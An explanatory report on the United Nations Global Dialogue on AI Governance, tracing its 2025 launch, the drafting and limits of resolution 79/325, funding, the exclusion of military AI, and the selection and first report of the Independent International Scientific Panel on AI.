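# The United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance

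## What did the United Nations launch on 25 September 2025?

The United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments discuss what rules, standards and safeguards the world should apply to people who build or use AI systems. Companies, researchers, engineers and civil society groups also take part, and UN documents call them "stakeholders".

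The United Nations launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 25 September 2025. Member states had created the Dialogue by a resolution of 26 August 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and meets next in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The August resolution also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI and report to the Dialogue each year.

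The Dialogue is a recurring meeting where 193 countries can talk about AI. It is not a regulator, and it cannot license a model, inspect a data centre or fine a company. It took this form largely because of how the UN makes decisions.

### The Assembly, its President and the Secretary-General

The General Assembly is the part of the UN where every member state has a seat and one vote. Under the rules in the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, a simple majority decides most questions, but a few important ones, such as the budget, need a two-thirds majority. Delegations usually negotiate a text informally until nobody objects, and the Assembly then adopts it without a vote. Diplomats call this consensus, though some states may dislike the text but not enough to force a vote.

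Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are not binding. Under *Chapter IV* of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Assembly "may make recommendations" to member states. It has firmer powers inside the organisation, where it approves the UN's budget and can set up new bodies. The resolution that created the Dialogue, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), uses those internal powers almost exclusively. In the 12 paragraphs of this resolution, numbered 79/325 and called "the founding resolution" here, states set up the Dialogue and the Panel and told UN officials how to support them. No paragraph requires a state to attend, change a law or act on anything it hears.

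The Assembly's President chairs its meetings for a one-year session starting in September, and the post rotates among five regional groups of countries. Annalena Baerbock, a former German foreign minister, took it up in September 2025. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and António Guterres has held the post since 2017. A Secretary-General can convene experts, publish proposals and make speeches, and Guterres did all three on AI. But a forum for member states needs their consent, and they agreed to less than his experts had asked for.

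### From an expert report to a resolution

Those experts sat on the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Its 39 members, from 33 countries, came from governments, companies and civil society and served in a personal capacity; the UN picked them from more than 2,000 nominations, according to its *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one, with seven recommendations, on 19 September 2024.

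Their main complaint was that many countries had been left out of earlier work on AI governance. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted which countries had joined each of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. They included the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declarations signed at the AI safety summits in Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven. Another 118 countries were party to none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group. Every country in the Western group had joined at least one.

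UN officials have relied on the figure of 118 ever since, including in the planning note for the launch. It is accurate for those seven initiatives, but it partly reflects the choice of sample. The Advisory Body left out UN instruments, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, and did not count a country as involved just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. Several of the seven also came from groups with restricted membership, such as the G7 and the G20, in which most countries could not take a full part. The count is therefore good evidence that a small group of mostly rich states wrote the early international texts on AI, but weaker evidence for the claim, often made alongside it, that 118 countries had never had a say on AI anywhere.

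As a remedy, the Advisory Body proposed a twice-yearly "policy dialogue" at the UN, held alongside existing meetings that the relevant people would already be attending. One meeting could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. At each, governments would lead a part on national approaches, and another part would draw on technology companies and civil society. The Advisory Body also wanted states to voluntarily report AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond.

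Three days after the report came out, on 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital technology. The Compact is annexed to a longer text, the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), and states adopted the whole without a vote. More than ten states had earlier broken the silence procedure on the Compact, under which a text stands unless somebody objects by a deadline, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2024), a German political foundation. On the day of adoption, Russia, with Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria, tried and failed to insert a paragraph against UN intervention in states' domestic affairs.

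States set out their commitment to the Dialogue in a single sentence. They would "initiate" it within the UN, involve governments and all relevant stakeholders, and hold it in the margins of existing UN conferences. The wording, which appears in a presentation by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, sets no frequency for the Dialogue.

States must have negotiated the Compact while the Advisory Body was still preparing its report, because the report was only three days old when they adopted the Compact. The two texts were certainly connected, since states cited the Advisory Body by name in the Compact when discussing a possible fund for AI. But the usual account, in which experts recommended and states then accepted, is a little too simple. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives more or less that account.

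The Compact left the details open, and negotiators did not settle them until the following August. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, which began in January 2025. By the third revision, in June, negotiators had explicitly limited the draft to non-military AI, according to *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy. On 26 August the Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus. Iraq's delegate spoke that day for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. He said that nobody should mistake the group's "considerable flexibility" in the talks for a retreat from its priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. One of its high priorities was capacity-building, which means helping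 countries gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions to develop, use and govern AI.

Set side by side, the proposal and the result look like this:

| | Advisory Body's proposal, September 2024 | What states accepted, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Subjects | One meeting mostly on opportunities, one mostly on risks | A single meeting with seven broad subjects to draw on |
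| AI incidents | Voluntary sharing of serious ones | No mention |
| Panel's reports | Discussion "as appropriate" | The Panel presents its report every year |
| Common understandings | A regular purpose of the dialogue | A one-off task for the two ambassadors who run the second session |

States strengthened the Advisory Body's proposal in one way. The Advisory Body had left discussion of the scientists' reports optional, but the UN General Assembly made the presentation of the Panel's annual report a fixed part of the programme. States cut back the proposal elsewhere, halving the number of meetings and dropping the exchange of incident reports. Having fewer meetings matters because the leading AI companies may release several models between sessions. Dropping the incident reports probably matters more, because they would have given governments something concrete to bring and a reason to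 compare what went wrong.

A government can still raise an incident under the general heading of "lessons learned", which states kept in the text. *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (Global Issues, 2025), a reprint of a UN News preview of the launch, still listed sharing "significant AI incidents" among the Dialogue's purposes, although states had adopted a text without it a month earlier.

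### The afternoon of 25 September

The founding resolution called for "a high-level multi-stakeholder informal meeting" to launch the Dialogue during the Assembly's high-level week in late September, when presidents and prime ministers come to New York. Governments were to send leaders and ministers ("high-level"), and people from outside government would also speak ("multi-stakeholder").

States did not define "informal", and the best guide to its meaning is the United Nations' plan for the afternoon, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials scheduled speeches and a summary by a youth representative, but no draft text, negotiation or vote. Nothing said in the room could commit a state to anything. The meeting was a ceremony with a first round of position statements, held a month after the Assembly had created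 the Dialogue.

The meeting was scheduled for 3 p.m. to 6 p.m. in the Trusteeship Council Chamber at UN headquarters. After a 45-minute opening, the plan left 125 minutes for statements from the floor. Countries got three minutes each and groups of countries got five, and the microphone cut off automatically. That allowed about 40 statements of three minutes each, to be shared among the UN's 193 member states, observers, UN agencies, companies and civil society groups. Officials spread speakers from outside government through the list instead of leaving them to the end.

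Baerbock chaired the launch. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2025), she said the Dialogue's objective was to ensure that "every country, large and small, has a voice in shaping this technology". She spent much of the speech on the obstacles to that, saying that a few companies control a large share of AI research, a few countries host the data centres, rules lag behind the technology, and AI's demand for energy could worsen climate change.

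Spain and Costa Rica spoke early because they had steered the negotiations. Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, called AI "unstoppable" but said that it "cannot be ungovernable", according to his office's account, *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (La Moncloa, 2025). He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a precedent for the UN's role. The comparison makes the Dialogue look stronger than it is, because the agency rests on a treaty and sends inspectors into nuclear plants, while the Dialogue has neither a treaty nor inspectors. Sánchez also pointed to a Spanish contribution of 3 million euros and offered to host the Panel's first meeting, which Spain hosted in April 2026. Foreign minister Arnoldo André Tinoco spoke for Costa Rica.

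The plan also included opening speeches from Bhutan, the United Arab Emirates and China, with examples of how AI could help poorer economies grow. Baiba Braže, Latvia's foreign minister, delivered the statement of the European Union (2025). She welcomed both new bodies and asked that the Panel include people from law, ethics and the social sciences as well as AI specialists. She also said the EU looked forward to "the First Global Dialogue next year in Geneva", which suggests that the governments present thought the real first session was still to come.

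Two American technology companies spoke at the launch, although the United States government stayed away. According to CSIS, Microsoft president Brad Smith called for narrowing the gap in capacity between countries and stressed how private investment in infrastructure could help. Meta also supported cooperation between companies and governments, but it encouraged other countries to follow the AI Action Plan that the White House had published in July. CSIS points out that both positions suit the companies' commercial interests, because countries trying to close the digital divide are potential customers.

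### What Guterres said the Dialogue was for

Secretary-General Guterres said in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting* that AI was already transforming the world and that the question was "whether we will govern this transformation together – or let it govern us".

Guterres grouped the UN's plans for AI under three pillars: policy (the Dialogue), science (the Panel) and capacity (help for countries that lack computing power, data and trained people). He had recently submitted a report on ways to pay for this help, and he promised consultations on a global fund. He also opened the call for Panel candidates that afternoon, and it ran until 31 October, according to IISD (2025), a research institute on sustainable development.

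He also gave the Dialogue three goals. It should help build safe and trustworthy AI systems grounded in international law, human rights and proper oversight. It should promote interoperability, which means that different countries' AI rules can work together without being identical. For example, a company might use one set of safety tests to satisfy several regulators. It should also encourage open innovation, including open-source tools, whose code anyone may use and change.

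This was Guterres's selection. In the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly had listed seven subjects, all meant to serve the Sustainable Development Goals (17 goals that UN members set in 2015) and help close digital divides between and within countries. Guterres moved most of the development agenda into his capacity pillar. He also spoke of "aligning rules", although states had agreed only to discuss whether their approaches were compatible. None of this contradicts the resolution, but a listener could easily have expected the Dialogue to do more than hold discussions.

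His most repeated claim was that every country would now, "for the first time", have "a seat at the table of AI". He was right about who may attend: any UN member can come to the Dialogue and ask to speak, whereas the G7 is not open to all of them. "For the first time" is harder to defend, because every member already had a vote on the Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024 and on the Compact, which Guterres himself called "the first universal agreement on AI governance". The Dialogue is new in being a regular forum, open to every member, that deals only with AI governance.

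About thirty UN members did not send delegations when the Dialogue met in Geneva ten months later. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026), from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports that 163 countries did. That is still a very good turnout by the standards of the seven initiatives that the Advisory Body had counted. Guterres told the opening session that "193 nations", the full UN membership, were stepping through the door together.

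### The launch and the first session

Many people date the start of the Dialogue to July 2026, and the UN's own wording has encouraged this. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, announced in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that the UN had "today kicked off a global dialogue". The trade press used similar wording, as in Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing* (2026).

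The launch was a single afternoon of statements. The Panel had no members yet, so there was no scientific report to discuss. The Geneva meeting was the first working session, and it lasted two days and included a preliminary report from the Panel. The Co-Chairs, two ambassadors, ran it and afterwards wrote a summary under their own authority. CADE's *UN launches Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short report written at the time about the New York meeting, also distinguished the launch from the first formal sessions, which were to begin in 2026.

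Guterres used a similar line in New York in 2025 and in Geneva in 2026, which adds to the confusion between the two events. The New York version contains the words "govern this transformation together". In the UN's text of the Geneva speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he asked "whether we will shape this transformation together — or let it shape us". The ITU press release of the same day quotes him as asking "whether we will govern it together – or let it govern us".

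### Timeline, September 2024 to September 2027

- **19 September 2024:** The Advisory Body publishes its final report and proposes a twice-yearly policy dialogue.
- **22 September 2024:** The General Assembly adopts the Compact, in which states decide to set up the Dialogue and the Panel.
- **January 2025:** Negotiations on the founding resolution begin, with Spain and Costa Rica in the lead.
- **26 August 2025:** The General Assembly adopts the founding resolution, 79/325.
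- **25 September 2025:** Baerbock chairs the launch in New York, and Guterres opens the call for Panel members.
- **April 2026:** The Panel holds its first meeting, in Spain.
- **June 2026:** The Panel publishes its preliminary report.
- **6–7 July 2026:** The Dialogue holds its first session, in Geneva.
- **3–4 May 2027:** The Dialogue holds its second session, in New York.
- **September 2027:** The General Assembly opens its eighty-second session. During that session it holds a high-level review of the Compact (the 2027 review), where it may decide the future of the Dialogue and the Panel.

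## What does the founding resolution allow the Dialogue to do?

The founding resolution allows governments and stakeholders to meet once a year to discuss AI governance, and two ambassadors to summarize what they heard. It allows very little else. States deliberately left several things out after eight months of talks, during which the drafts were at times much more ambitious than the adopted text.

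### The purpose and the seven subjects

In paragraph 4 of the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". Diplomats choose the verbs in UN texts carefully, and "discuss" and "share" are weak ones. Participants have no mandate to recommend, decide or monitor anything.

States listed seven subjects for the discussions, all meant to serve development:

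- the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the interoperability and compatibility of governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems, in line with international law
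- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The list is open-ended because states introduced it with the word "including", so governments can also raise topics such as job losses or data centres' electricity use.

The item on capacity is by far the longest of the seven. In the draft of 4 June 2025 it read only "capacity gaps". By 24 June negotiators had added the references to computing power, skills and existing UN programmes, and had made open-source AI a seventh subject. Developing countries had pressed hardest for capacity-building, so they had some reason to be pleased with the longer wording, although it provides for discussing computing power, not supplying it.

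The organisers of the Geneva session sorted the seven subjects into four groups. *UN AI Governance*, a guide from Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that follows UN talks on technology, shows which subjects went into each group. The organisers put safety with interoperability, capacity with open source, and human rights with transparency and oversight, and left the broad "implications" item in its own group.

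### Two days a year, attached to another conference

Under paragraph 5, the annual meeting alternates between Geneva and New York. Its programme must include a plenary open to stakeholders, a segment for leaders and ministers, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions.

Two days is little time to cover all of this. If every member state spoke for three minutes, the limit at the New York launch, the statements alone would take nearly ten hours.

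The Dialogue meets alongside a larger UN conference, which saves small delegations a trip but means the organisers must follow that conference's schedule. In paragraph 6, states attached the 2026 session to the AI for Good Global Summit, which the ITU runs in Geneva, and the 2027 session to the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation in New York. They used the word "initially" and named no host event for 2028 or later. In paragraph 12, they left the decision on whether to continue the arrangements to the 2027 review.

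States opened the Dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders" without defining "relevant" or specifying who decides which stakeholders qualify. In practice, the organisers decide through registration and accreditation, and they may set different terms for each session.

### What the Co-Chairs control

The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador were the Co-Chairs for 2026, and the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue lists the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis for 2027.

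Under paragraph 7, the Co-Chairs identify the main topics and draft a summary of the session. These modest tasks involve more discretion than anything else in the resolution. The session has two days for seven broad subjects, so the Co-Chairs have to decide which ones get a full discussion and which only a mention. In the summary, they choose which of several hundred statements to record and how to describe disagreements.

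The May draft required the Co-Chairs to write the summary in consultation with member states and stakeholders, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The adopted text does not include this requirement. It also sets no deadline for the summary and no procedure for a government that thinks the Co-Chairs have misreported its position.

The United Nations FAQ says the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum" and that the Co-Chairs' summary is deliberately designed to let every country take part on an equal footing. This argument has some merit, because small delegations often cannot staff a line-by-line negotiation, and a summary can record an idea that one large state would have struck out of an agreed text. But Global Partners Digital is also right that the lack of negotiation reduces the summary's political weight. Governments make no commitments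 in the summary, so a minister can ignore it without breaking a promise.

### No power to make rules and no vote on outcomes

Unlike the General Assembly, the Dialogue cannot make recommendations, because states gave it no voting rules, no quorum and no way of adopting a text. If everyone present favoured a common format for safety tests, for example, the Co-Chairs could record that, but governments would then have to take the idea to the Assembly or another body with the power to act on it.

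The resolution also requires little follow-up. In paragraph 9, states encouraged UN agencies to "take into consideration" what the Panel and the Dialogue contribute on capacity-building, but did not ask them to report on whether they had done so. Governments and companies don't have to report either, so a company can announce a commitment at one session and never mention it at the next.

Paragraph 8 qualifies the FAQ's line about negotiation. It requires the Co-Chairs of the second session to hold talks among governments to agree on common understandings, as an input to the 2027 review. These understandings fall short of rules, but this is the only point at which states have to agree on something.

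### Who pays and who does the work

The Dialogue has no budget of its own. In paragraph 10, states asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", a standard UN phrase meaning officials must do the new work with the money and people they already have.

Just before the Assembly adopted the resolution, a Secretariat official read out an estimate of the combined cost of the Panel and the Dialogue. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025) gives $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026. Even the higher figure is about 0.003% of the UN's regular budget for 2026.

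These numbers exclude travel and daily allowances, which the Secretariat assumed donors would cover. They also exclude the cost of holding the meetings, which the official said nobody could yet estimate because states had not settled the timing, location and conference services. The official added that the Secretariat might ask for more money for 2026. The United Kingdom's delegate complained that states were adopting the resolution without knowing its full cost.

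It was a poor time to seek more money. For 2025, the Secretary-General had asked for $8.5 million to start carrying out the Pact for the Future, which includes the Compact. The Assembly gave him $2.9 million and seven posts, IISD reports. It then cut the UN's regular budget for 2026 to $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

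The Dialogue also has no permanent secretariat. Four parts of the UN serve as a joint secretariat alongside their other duties: the ITU, UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the Secretary-General's office. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the 2026 session.

Negotiators had considered a firmer arrangement. Their February outline included "a secretariat located within the UN", and their first full draft, of 19 March, named the digital office, the ITU and UNESCO as the bodies to draw on, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records that they removed the names in June and added the limit on resources. The same three bodies ended up doing the work anyway. The deletion mattered mainly because no agency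 now has a mandate from states to run the Dialogue, and the next Secretary-General could give the job to somebody else.

Voluntary contributions are supposed to fill the funding gap. In paragraph 11, states encouraged governments, companies, banks, foundations and other donors to support both bodies, for example by paying for people from developing countries to attend. Contributions must be "made public in the interest of full transparency". Negotiators added that condition in the third revision, one of the few times they made the text stricter.

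The condition matters because companies that build AI are among the donors states had in mind. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025), by a policy researcher and a German foreign ministry official writing in a personal capacity, points out that the digital office has only a handful of secure posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding. It calls for clear vetting criteria to keep rich donors from buying political influence. States wrote no such criteria. Publishing a donor's name lets outsiders spot a conflict of interest, but it does not stop an official from accepting the money.

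So far the published list gives little cause for alarm. The UN's FAQ lists four contributors that helped people attend the Dialogue: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations (Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation) and Slovakia's foreign ministry. None is a technology company, and the joint secretariat chose who received support. But the list gives no amounts and covers only help with participation, while the duty in paragraph 11 applies to any voluntary contribution to the functioning of the Panel or the Dialogue.

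### Eight months of drafting

In November 2024 Philémon Yang, then President of the General Assembly, asked the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to lead the talks, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The official timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists twelve meetings with member states between January and June 2025 and two with stakeholders, a consultation in February and an information session in April. Stakeholders could also send written comments until 21 February, almost a month before the first draft was available.

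The two ambassadors first circulated an outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), on 28 February. A full draft, known as the zero draft, followed on 19 March. States went through it five times, and four revisions followed.

Early drafts of the resolution would have created a larger structure. Under the zero draft, the first Dialogue would have met in New York in September 2025. The first revision, of 15 May, included a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the General Assembly in which governments would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work, help choose its members and decide when and where the Dialogue met. The plenary, which was later dropped, would have given the Dialogue a standing group of governments to support it between sessions.

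The second revision, on 4 June, removed most of that. In a covering letter on the United Nations (2025) website, the ambassadors explained that they had worked from states' own edits and from "bridging proposals" where states disagreed. These proposals seem to have consisted largely of deletions. The revision dropped the plenary and reduced the September 2025 Dialogue to a "side event", which became an "informal meeting" in July. As a result, the New York launch was an afternoon of speeches.

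On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent states the fourth revision as the "final draft" and gave them until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The text that the Assembly adopted in August differs from this draft on several points.

The United Nations' June and July drafts share the title *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*. The table compares the key wording in the February outline, the second, third and fourth revisions, and the adopted resolution.

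| Text (2025) | Military AI | Choosing the Panel | What the Dialogue leads to, apart from summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | No mention | Open nominations "overseen by a selection committee" | "Non-binding outputs" |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Compact's commitments are for "the non-military domain" | The Secretary-General recommends "a closed list", and the Assembly appoints | "A substantive chapter on AI governance" in the 2027 review |
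| Third revision, 24 June | The resolution "does not touch the development or use" of military AI | "A list", with at most two people "of the same nationality" | "A Resolution on AI governance" before the 2027 review |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The activities of both bodies are "limited to the non-military domain" | At most two people "of the same affiliation" | "A declaration reflecting common understandings" |
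| Adopted text, 26 August | As in the fourth revision | At most two people "of the same nationality or affiliation" | Consultations "to agree on common understandings" |

### How military AI dropped out

The February outline did not exclude military subjects. In the second revision, negotiators used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact, so a government could still have argued that the two new bodies might consider military subjects. Three weeks later, negotiators extended the exclusion to the resolution itself, but they wrote only that it "focuses on" non-military AI, which might have left room for an occasional military question.

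The July wording closed both gaps by changing "focuses on" to "limited to" and by applying the limit to the work of the Panel and the Dialogue as well as to the resolution. States kept this almost word for word in August. A chair can now rule a statement on autonomous weapons out of order, and the Panel cannot choose to write a brief on them.

The exclusion of military AI is in the preamble, which gives the background to the resolution, rather than in the numbered paragraphs, which set out what states decided. A lawyer might argue that this gives it less legal force. Politically, the placement probably makes little difference, because any delegation that objects to a military reference can cite the sentence. Russia's delegate did so on the day of adoption and said that other UN bodies were already dealing with military AI.

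States kept military AI out of the Dialogue but discuss it elsewhere in the United Nations. In November 2024 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a draft resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024).

The limit is harder to apply to systems with both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that reads satellite images can map flood damage or help pick targets. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), written while the second revision was under discussion, warned that the limit could exclude many such "dual-use" systems with clear implications for human rights.

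The final wording is a little less restrictive than that. States excluded AI "for military purposes", so the exclusion depends on how a system is used. Participants can discuss a general-purpose model that an army also uses, as long as they stick to its civilian uses. This limit is still awkward to apply. A discussion of whether a model is safe has to stop when it reaches how the developer's military customers use it, even though governments may have the strongest reasons to worry about those uses.

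### Who chooses the scientists

The Panel's report is a fixed part of every session, so whoever picks the Panel's members has some influence over what the Dialogue discusses. Negotiators changed the selection method in every draft.

Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts and the Assembly would have elected another 40 as advisers. The May plan proposed an independent appointment committee of 20. The Secretary-General would appoint half its members, and governments would nominate and elect the other half. Global Partners Digital considered this an important improvement because it put the committee between governments and the scientists.

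In June, negotiators dropped the committee and adopted a simpler method in which the Secretary-General recommends 40 names and the Assembly appoints them. The word "closed", which they deleted in the third revision, had implied that states could accept or reject the list as a whole but not replace individual names. Deleting it gave governments an argument for challenging individual names, at some risk to the Panel's independence.

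Negotiators also added safeguards in the third revision. They barred UN employees from the Panel and required the disclosure of conflicts of interest, which they had only encouraged in early June.

The June draft allowed no more than two members of the same nationality, which stops any country from dominating, including the few where most leading AI companies are based. In July negotiators replaced this with a limit of two members per affiliation. That would have kept any one university or company from taking many seats, but a single country could have had ten members if each had a different employer. In August states applied both limits. No country can now hold more than 5% of the seats, which helps with balance but may force the Secretary-General to pass over some strong candidates from the United States and China.

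The June drafts provided for "due consideration" of nominations from member states and of "other nominations". The July draft mentioned neither, and the adopted text restored only the provision for member states' nominations. Anyone can still answer the Secretary-General's open call, including scientists without government backing, but the text does not instruct him to give the same consideration to nominations that don't come from member states.

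### From a resolution to common understandings

The sharpest dispute was over whether governments should have to produce a joint result in addition to the annual summary. Everyone seems to have accepted the summary, which was in every draft from March onwards.

Under the May draft, in years when the Dialogue met in New York, its Co-Chairs would have held consultations on a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt. The second revision had no declaration, only a chapter on AI in the 2027 review. The third revision went furthest, proposing a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance. The resolution would not have been binding, but governments would have had to negotiate every line and either accept the result or vote against it. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) describes this proposal as a contentious point in the talks.

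The July draft replaced the Dialogue's proposed resolution with a declaration, which stakeholders could also have endorsed. The August text then replaced "negotiations to elaborate a declaration" with "consultations to agree on common understandings". CADE considers this the most significant change from the July draft.

States lost the requirement to produce a titled document, and companies and civil society groups no longer have anything to sign. "Consultations" is also a looser word than "negotiations", and a chair can more easily declare consultations finished. The Group of 77 (2025) had wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue", but the August wording does not seem clear.

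But the adopted text gives the job of finding agreement to the Dialogue's own Co-Chairs, who will have just chaired the discussion or be about to chair it. The third and fourth revisions had given that job to diplomats outside the Dialogue. If states agree on anything in 2027, it will therefore be more closely tied to the Dialogue than the declaration would have been.

The Panel reports to the Dialogue, but the adopted text gives the Dialogue no formal way to suggest questions for the Panel to study, a smaller loss that has had less attention. The February outline allowed such suggestions, and in May the Co-Chairs were still supposed to pass them on from participants. Under the adopted text, the Panel's co-chairs instead hear governments' views in the General Assembly, up to twice a year.

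### Adoption without a vote

The President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft, and the Assembly adopted it on the morning of 26 August 2025. The presiding officer asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the text and heard no objection. General Assembly records list the resolution as "Adopted without vote".

Spain led the talks, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the same day that this reflected "broad support from the international community". That may well be true, but a decision without a vote cannot prove it. Nobody counted how many states were in favour, and the record doesn't show which delegations were enthusiastic, indifferent or absent.

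Some states let the resolution pass without agreeing with all of it. After the decision, Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, and the United States dissociated itself from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals and to gender. A state that dissociates itself from a text lets it pass but records that it does not support it. The European Union joined the consensus but said it was not entirely satisfied.

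Consensus shows that no government thought the resolution worth opposing publicly. Later that morning, the United States called a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. Any delegation could have called a vote on the AI resolution too, but none did, probably in part because the text had become so easy to accept, with no binding duties, no new budget line and no military content.

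When the Assembly later appointed the Panel's 40 members, it did hold a recorded vote. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against. States were voting on the appointments and not on the Dialogue, but the result shows that 117 governments actively supported putting part of the resolution into practice, well short of the 193 that UN officials often mention.

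## How does the scientific panel inform the Dialogue?

The Panel informs the Dialogue through its annual report and thematic briefs, which are papers on single subjects. Its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July, five days before the Geneva session opened. The Panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it describes what researchers know and leaves governments to decide what to do.

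### Who sits on the Panel

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN's rules for outside experts, each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. They must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest.

According to the United Nations FAQ on the Panel, the open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for every seat. Guterres chose 40 candidates for their expertise, while also considering discipline, gender, region and governments' nominations. The group has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members, the most the founding resolution allows.

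The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026 for terms that end on 11 February 2029. The United States, which considers the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states supported the list of members, the United States and Paraguay opposed it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

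States voted on the list as a whole, so a government that disliked one name had to accept it, abstain or oppose all 40. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. He said this person's close links with Russian institutions and management role at a leading state-owned bank raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Panel's only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov. Members' disclosures should help settle such objections, but the Panel did not include them in its report, so other governments cannot use them to judge whether Ukraine was right.

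### A report in three months

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as the Panel's co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who received the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for her work on press freedom.

The Panel divided into seven working groups, one for each domain of the report. Its members met in person for three days and held more than 60 meetings online. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the writing took about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. She added that the report's numbers ran only through May, which in this field "already feels like a while ago".

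This is very fast for an international scientific assessment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, takes six to seven years over each cycle. That leaves time for extensive review of drafts. The AI Panel published first and plans to consult outside experts more widely afterwards.

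The haste shows in places. In the summary, the Panel wrote that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, covers only the United States and starts from 1940. The Panel also repeated the figure of 118 uninvolved countries without mentioning its limits. These errors don't undermine the main findings, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught them.

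### What the Panel found

The table gives one finding from each of the seven domains.

| Domain | One of the findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its likely direction | Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes |
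| The economy | Young Americans in jobs exposed to AI saw a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% |
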